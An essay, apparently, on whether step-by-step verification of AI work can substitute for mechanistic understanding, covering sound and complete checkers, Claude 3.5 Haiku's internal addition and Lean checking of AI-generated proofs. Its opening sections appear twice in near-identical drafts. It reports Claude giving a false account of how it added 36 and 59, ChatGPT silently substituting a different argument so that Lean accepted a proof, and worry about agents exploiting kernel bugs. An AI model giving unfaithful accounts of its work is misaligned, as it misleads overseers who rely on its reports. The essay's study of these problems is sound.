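# Can step-by-step verification of an AI's computation stand in for understanding it?

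## What is being checked, and what would count as understanding?

Verification and interpretability are two approaches to deciding how far to trust an AI system's work. Step-by-step verification means checking that each step of a proof, a computation or a written record obeys stated rules. The checker need not know why the system took those steps. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out which parts inside a system produce a given behaviour, and tests its answers by altering those parts and observing what changes. The question of whether checking could replace explanation arises because developers design a training process, and that process produces the system's capabilities. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

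### How a language model produces text

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula arranged in layers. Each layer contains many small units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the neuron's output, called its activation, is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and f is the function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations vary with the input. One run of the whole calculation, from first layer to last, is called a forward pass.

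The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever it makes mistakes on examples. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the programmers know every number in the finished network but may not know what any particular group of numbers is for.

A language model is a network that takes text as input and produces a score for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. After each pass, software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A page of prose takes many hundreds of passes.

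Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The written steps work like scratch paper because each token becomes input to later passes, but they don't show what happens inside each pass.

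Developers also connect models to tools such as web browsers and command lines, and the combination is called an AI agent. An agent leaves a log of what it did as well as what it wrote.

There are four things to check. The first is the final claim, which is true or false regardless of how the system reached it. The second is the arithmetic, meaning whether this output really came from these weights and this input. Cryptographers can attach what *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls a "proof of inference" to an output to show this. The third and fourth are the written reasoning and the recorded actions, which together make up the trace. A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. A model can reach a true claim by bad reasoning, and flawless arithmetic can produce a false claim if the weights encode something false about the world.

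"Written reasoning" can mean several things. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw chain of thought, the summary a company may release in its place, and the explanation the user reads. A summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that would have shown a reader where the model was unsure.

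### Specifications and checkers

Checking anything requires a specification, an exact statement of what the work must satisfy. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write provably correct programs, gives a short example for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The list must contain at least one number, no number in the list may exceed the result, and the result must be in the list. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a program could ignore the list, always return 2,147,483,647 (the largest number the format allows), and still satisfy the specification.

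A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects programs. Let Y be the set of acceptable programs and Z the set that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if Z ⊆ Y, so that it accepts nothing bad, and complete if Y ⊆ Z, so that it rejects nothing good. Ordinary software testing is unsound. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is whether the program answers "true" for 3, a program that just compares its input with 3 will pass.

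Formal verification tools try to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. They are sound relative to the specification but incomplete. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both sound and complete. In practice, a correct program may fail verification until its author adds hints that help the tool complete the proof.

Some checkers are sound only with high probability. If a checker runs random tests, and each test exposes a false claim at least half the time regardless of earlier results, a false claim passes twenty tests with a probability below one in a million. For written reasoning, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a checker that rejects a faulty argument at its first wrong step from one that only has to reject the argument as a whole. The same paper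 notes that logicians use "sound" and "complete" differently. They call a logical system sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

When the checker is a language model, neither property is guaranteed. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that such a checker may reject good arguments and accept bad ones near the limit of its competence. In that study, the checker's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

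### The three parts of a guarantee

From here on, a guarantee means a claim with three parts: the property assured, the cases it covers, and the assumptions it rests on. People tend to quote the property and leave out the cases and assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a "100% guarantee", but only "given specified assumptions".

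If a verification tool accepts the program that finds the largest number, the property checked is that the result is the greatest element, and the cases covered are all non-empty lists, including those nobody will ever try. The assumptions are that the tool has no relevant bug, that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and that the customer wanted the greatest element. The prime-number test assures a right answer only for the number 3.

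Statistical evidence has the same form. If a system runs on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than three inputs in a thousand. But this applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and the test would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, notes both that assumptions about the distribution of inputs may not hold in practice and that probabilistic methods can miss rare events.

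Guarantees also go out of date. This matters a good deal for agents, because new instructions, a new tool or a new document in an agent's context can change its behaviour while the surrounding code stays the same. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, lists upkeep among the conditions for relying responsibly on software that nobody fully understands, along with explicit assumptions and a visible record of what remains unknown. Li and colleagues similarly ask researchers who make claims about reasoning traces to name the target property and the material examined for each claim, and to mark every link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

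### Three senses of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Someone seeking such understanding may want to predict what the network will do on new inputs, to predict what will happen if a part is changed, or to have an account that a person can hold in mind and reason with. A good mechanistic explanation would meet all three aims, but it is easy to meet one without the others.

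It is possible to predict what a model will do without knowing how it does it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) compares the mistakes that language models make in long additions with a formula that has one adjustable number, p. The formula assumes that the model has an independent probability p of making an error at each place where a certain kind of carry occurs, so it gets a sum with n such places right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 and there are five such places, that is about 59 per cent. The formula often matches the observed pattern of errors, though not for every model, and it does not describe what happens inside the network.

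An account can also be plausible and easy to grasp but false. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding six and eight in ordinary base ten, then converting the total to a month. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months of the year in a circle, which suggested that a model would move six steps round it instead. To test this, the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into a plain addition problem. If the model had moved round a circle of twelve, those activations should have held only "February". Instead, the model usually output 14, sometimes as 114, and never a month.

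At the other extreme, a complete list of a network's weights, run on a computer, lets us predict every output and the result of every possible intervention, but no one would call that list an explanation. I think this is the main reason to keep the third sense, even though it is vague. Without it, the weights of any network would count as a perfect account of that network.

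## What is being checked, and what would count as understanding?

Verification and interpretability are two ways to decide how far to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work. Step-by-step verification means checking that each step of a proof, a computation or a written record obeys stated rules. The checker need not know why the system took those steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts inside a system produce a given behaviour, and test their answers by altering those parts and observing what changes. The question of whether checking could replace explanation arises because developers mostly cannot explain the AI systems they build. They design the training process that produces a system's capabilities, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand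 the resulting mechanisms.

### How a language model produces text

A neural network is a very large arithmetical formula arranged in layers. Each layer has many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the result, called the neuron's activation, is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and f might turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with the input. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation, from the first layer to the last.

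The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever it makes mistakes on examples. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the developers can read every number in the finished network and still have no idea what a particular group of numbers is for.

A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a score for every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and a page of prose takes hundreds of them.

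Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The written steps work like scratch paper, since each token becomes input to the model's later forward passes, but they don't show the computation inside each pass.

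Developers also connect models to tools such as web browsers and command lines to make AI agents. An agent's log records what it did as well as what it wrote.

A verifier can check four things: the final claim, the arithmetic, the written reasoning and the recorded actions. The last two make up the trace. The final claim is true or false however the system reached it. Checking the arithmetic means checking that this output came from these weights and this input, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls a certificate of this a "proof of inference". A system that passes one of these checks may still fail another. A model can reach a true claim by bad reasoning, and correct arithmetic can produce a false claim, because the network computes exactly what its weights specify and the weights may encode errors about the world.

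"Written reasoning" can mean the raw chain of thought, the summary that a company may release in its place, or the explanation that a user finally reads. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown a reader where the model was unsure.

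### Specifications and checkers

Checking anything requires a specification, an exact statement of what the work must satisfy. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write provably correct programs, gives a small example for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The list must contain at least one number, no number in the list may exceed the result, and the result must occur in the list. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it, a program that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number the format allows, would satisfy the specification.

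A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects programs. Let Y be the set of acceptable programs and Z the set that the checker accepts. The checker is sound if Z ⊆ Y, so that it accepts nothing bad, and complete if Y ⊆ Z, so that it rejects nothing good. Ordinary software testing is unsound. Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is whether the program answers "true" for 3. A program that answers "true" only for 3 passes, even though it is wrong about every other prime.

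Formal verification tools try to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. They are sound relative to the specification, meaning that any program they verify meets it, but incomplete, meaning that they can fail to verify a correct program. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both sound and complete. In practice, a correct program may fail verification until the programmer adds hints that help the tool complete the proof.

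Some checkers are sound only with high probability. If a checker runs random tests, and each has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim regardless of earlier results, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests. For written reasoning, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a checker that rejects a faulty argument at its first wrong step from one that only has to reject the argument as a whole. It also warns that logicians use "sound" and "complete" differently, calling a logical system sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

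When the checker is itself a language model, neither property is guaranteed. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that such a checker may reject good arguments and accept bad ones near the limit of its competence. In that study, the accuracy of the checker's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has three parts: the property it assures, the cases it covers, and the assumptions it rests on. People tend to quote the property and leave out the rest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a "100% guarantee", but only "given specified assumptions".

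If a verification tool accepts the program that finds the largest number, the property established is that the result is the greatest element in the list. The cases covered are all non-empty lists, including those never tested. The assumptions are that the tool has no relevant bug, that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and that the customer wanted the greatest element. The prime-number test, by contrast, assures a right answer only for the number 3.

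Statistical evidence fits the same form. If a system runs on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than three inputs in a thousand. But this conclusion covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and the test would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that assumptions about the distribution of inputs may not hold in practice and that probabilistic methods can miss rare events.

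Guarantees also go out of date. This matters a good deal for agents, because new instructions, a new tool or a new document in an agent's context can change its behaviour even when the surrounding code stays the same. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists upkeep over time, explicit assumptions and a visible record of what remains unknown among the conditions for relying responsibly on software that nobody fully understands. Similarly, Li and colleagues ask researchers who make claims about reasoning traces to name each claim's target property and the material behind it, and to mark every link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

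### Senses of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. We can separate three goals here: predicting what the network will do on new inputs, predicting what will happen if somebody changes one of its parts, and having an account that a person can hold in mind and reason with. A good mechanistic explanation would achieve all three, but it is surprisingly easy to achieve one without the others.

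Predicting a model's behaviour does not require explaining its mechanism. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) compares the mistakes language models make in addition with a formula that has one adjustable number, p. The formula assumes that the model errs independently with probability p at each place where a certain kind of carry occurs, so a sum with n such places comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 and there are five such places, that probability is about 59 per cent. The formula often matches the observed pattern of errors, though not for every model, and it does not describe what happens inside the network.

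An account of a model's computation can also be plausible and easy to grasp, but false. Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights are public, works out "six months after August" by adding six and eight in base ten and then converting the total to a month. Researchers had found that language models represent the months of the year in a circle, so a natural account was that the model moves six steps round it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by copying the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition problems. If the model had moved round a circle of twelve, those activations should have held only "February". Instead, the model output the ordinary sum (14 in this example, or occasionally 114) in more than 60 per cent of trials, and it never output a month.

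At the other extreme, a complete list of a network's weights, run on a computer, predicts every output and the result of every possible intervention, but no one would call that list an explanation. This is the main reason to keep requiring an account that a person can grasp, even though the requirement is vague. Without it, every network's weights would count as a perfect account of the network.

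It is easy to read too much into the results of interventions. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions, a sentence reporting that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, and looked for signs of the hint inside the model when it later explained its answer. In one model, a pattern of activations closely tracked the hint, and altering the pattern shifted the scores for the next token of the explanation. This does not prove that the explanation draws on the hint, because altering a second pattern, built by the same procedure from scrambled hint labels, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A network can contain information, and altering that information can change the output, even if the network does not use it in the way a proposed account claims.

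### A worked example: 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model outputs 95 without writing out any steps, so the addition happens inside the forward pass. To trace it, the researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy whose units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing.

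They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another tracks only last digits. In that path, a feature that works like an entry in an addition table is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path determines the answer alone, because "near 92" leaves several candidates and "ends in 5" leaves one in every ten numbers. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

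Llama-3.1-8B combines ambiguous parts in a similar way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes one component inside the model that tracks only a sum's remainder when divided by 5, so 14 looks the same as 4, 9 or 19, and another with a period of 20 that distinguishes 14 from those numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. But when they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. A likely reason, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learns to do sums without such a guide. The explanation also comes from later forward passes than the answer, and those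 passes don't have to use whatever produced the 95. Researchers have since tried to make models' explanations match their computations by training them to describe their own internals, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

We can apply the four kinds of scrutiny to this sum, starting with checking the answer. This takes a second with a calculator and establishes that 95 is right in this case, if the calculator works. Testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would show how the model does on every one of them, at least for that wording of the question and as long as the same prompt always yields the same output. The domain is small enough to check every case without knowing about the paths.

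A recomputation would rerun the forward pass with the same weights and the same prompt. If the result matches, the 95 is consistent with those weights and that prompt. The match does not prove that Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the 95, since any system that adds correctly returns the same answer. If the model had output 94, the recomputation would have confirmed the 94. The recomputation repeats every multiplication, but it does not reveal the two paths, which are patterns across many multiplications.

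Reading the explanation gives the most misleading result. Six and nine do make 15; three, five and one do make 9. An auditor going line by line would find nothing to object to, because as a method of adding the explanation is correct. As a report of what happened it is false, and nothing on the page gives that away. The difference could matter to somebody trying to anticipate mistakes. A reader who believed the story would watch for a forgotten carry, which turns 95 into 85, when the thing to watch is a poor estimate of size or a wrong entry in the addition table. (A log of actions would add nothing here, since the model used no tools.)

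Looking inside the model exposes the mismatch and also supports some predictions. The same table-entry feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year before the first volume ends in 9 and the right date is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's date changed to 1998, as it should if the account is right. The account correctly identifies which path an intervention will disrupt, but it does not reliably predict the resulting digit. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the original sum and got 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, but it gave 91.

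Tracing the paths is also slow. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, and Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The diagram of the paths also isn't enough to establish that 95 is correct. The same design with a size estimate ten too low would output 85, and someone would need the calculator to catch the error.

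## What does a proof checker guarantee when nobody understands the proof?

Nobody can check a claim about infinitely many numbers by trying them all, so mathematicians prove it instead. A program can check the proof if somebody writes it in a formal language, spelling out every inference down to the basic rules of logic. Writing proofs this way used to take people years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems can now produce proofs that pass every check before any person has read them.

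### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. It is also a programming language that treats a proof as a kind of program. In ordinary programming, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and many languages reject code that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and the values of that type are its proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem's hypotheses to the inputs of a function, its conclusion to the type of the output, and its proof to the code in between.

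Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement, which means that for any two propositions p and q, if we have a proof h of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof term. Lean's kernel, a small program that every proof has to pass, starts by looking up `And.intro`, a basic rule that takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another, and returns a proof of the two joined by "and". Here the first input is `h.right`, the second half of h, which proves q, and the second input is `h.left`, which proves p. The whole term therefore proves "q and p", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the inputs were swapped, the term would prove "p and q". That is also true, given h, but it isn't the statement, so the kernel would reject the proof.

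Almost nobody writes a long proof this way. People and AI systems mostly write commands called tactics, which tell Lean to do things like simplify an equation or search the library for a useful fact. Lean runs the tactics to build the proof term. A tactic can have bugs without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished term no matter how it was built.

Proofs also depend on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, so a reader can check whether the author has added another or used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation, but Lean uses type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper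 by B. Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory into set theory with added axioms about very large infinities.

Most Lean proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. An author can cite any of those theorems without proving it again. The definitions matter even more for trust, because they determine what a statement means.

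### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes the prime numbers. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where i² = −1 and x is the "real part". The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If true, it limits as tightly as possible how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

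On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments and no paper to explain it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages. Alpöge chose not to publish that version, and wrote of not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

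Lean users had previously checked proofs they didn't fully understand. In 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked them to validate a complicated new proof. Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed it with only minor corrections and, according to slides from Lean (2026), without fully understanding it. But unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Scholze's proof had a human author who could explain it.

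The certification took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities published it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The statement answers, in order, four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the release, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard meant them for anyone who hears that an AI-generated proof "was checked in Lean" and wonders what that implies.

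### Does the code prove what people think it proves?

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, because Lean can't check what the author meant. Suppose somebody writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." This statement is false even though it looks right and compiles, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, whereas the real theorem is only about positive numbers.

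This slip does little harm, since the statement is false and a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something named "Fermat's Last Theorem".

The statement can also be too long to read comfortably. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. The proof is some evidence, because if a faulty definition left a real group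 off the list, the classification would be false and should have no proof. But if a faulty definition let too much onto the list, the statement could still be true and provable, and the proof would not reveal the error.

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but belongs to a different theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of these, about 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main result. In the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the headline theorem in Lean is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but readers can easily assume that Lean code published with a paper certifies the paper. People make this mistake about their own work too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files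 that back up claims on the same website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen claims on the site went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. In that statement, every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, provided that s is not a negative even number and not 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each condition is for. Without the first, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The second concerns a point where ζ has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler's first formal version lacked this condition until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed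 out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the version without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Because the value isn't 0, the condition is unnecessary but harmless.

No kernel would have detected that problem. Finding it required people who knew what the hypothesis was supposed to mean, but they could do so by reading a line of code and its definitions, without following any of the proof.

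Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. Compiling proofs of this size can be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files within a day, and all of them got the same exported proof.

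Buzzard's third concern is that even then, the code might not prove the statement that a reader sees. Lean lets authors define new names and notation, so one file among 175,187 others could change what a familiar symbol means without changing how the final theorem looks. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement with its proof left blank. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and both found a match. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

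### What if the kernel is wrong?

The last of Buzzard's questions is whether the proof relies on a bug in the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof that did, an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

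The disproof was worthless because of a bug in Lean's official kernel. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition, which allowed a proof to establish a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug made it possible to "prove" anything. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements.

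Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel had skipped, but it accepted the disproof because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its maintainers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, as long as people keep both up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical. Paulson compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when your own car breaks down, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

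I think later events mostly support de Moura. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. But two kernels' failures can't be treated as independent. Whoever writes the proof can look for weaknesses in both and combine them in a single file, as the Collatz file did. Some kernels also share parts of their design. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design.

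A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is right. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes how that summer's bug reports led to con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under his supervision. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. The proof also assumes that a form of set theory is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of that strength can prove its own consistency. The proof does not cover the software that turns con-leche's source code into a running program, so Breitner made a translation into the language Rust, called con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking procedure. As de Moura argues in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

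All of these kernels accepted Alpöge's proof. Con-leche took a little over three minutes on Sutherland's machine and nanoda took 28 minutes. Lean4lean hit a built-in time limit on five of the 175,187 files, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the copy that came with Lean couldn't process one of the proof's definitions and returned no verdict. The kernels worked from an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with them. This is a sensible precaution because faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such bug in Lean, which made a nonsensical proof look as though it had passed.

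Claude had a hand in the proof, in one of the kernels and, through the coding tool Sutherland used, in running the checks, which is a fair cause for worry. But nanoda is Bailey's work, many other people repeated the compilation, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the exported proof and run a checker on it. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid the effort of a real proof. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked, and calls the concern theoretical.

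### Turning a formal proof into a readable one

On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without friction, can break down after a finite time. It had already been written up in a form people can read. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The strategy of that proof was clear, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results had formal proofs, so passing a proof checker does not show how well digested a result is.

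Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted the short version and that its theorems are exactly those in the file of blank statements. A minor uncertainty remains because the two versions use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland had not formally checked that every underlying definition means the same in both.

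The short version doesn't make the theorem more certain in practice, but it gives people far less to work through. Michael Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. At that point, the version a number theorist could read was still incomplete, even though a computer could check the full proof.

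When Lean accepts a formal proof, the readable version may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

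This happens because the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and the kernel accepts any valid proof, whether or not it resembles the written one. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can only succeed by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a result OpenAI announced in September, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down for a fluid under an outside force. At one point the written proof bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. A bound that uses fewer derivatives is a stronger claim, so Lean has not confirmed the paper's estimate. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem, and the researchers take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.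 They argue that it needs the same scrutiny from other mathematicians as any other paper.

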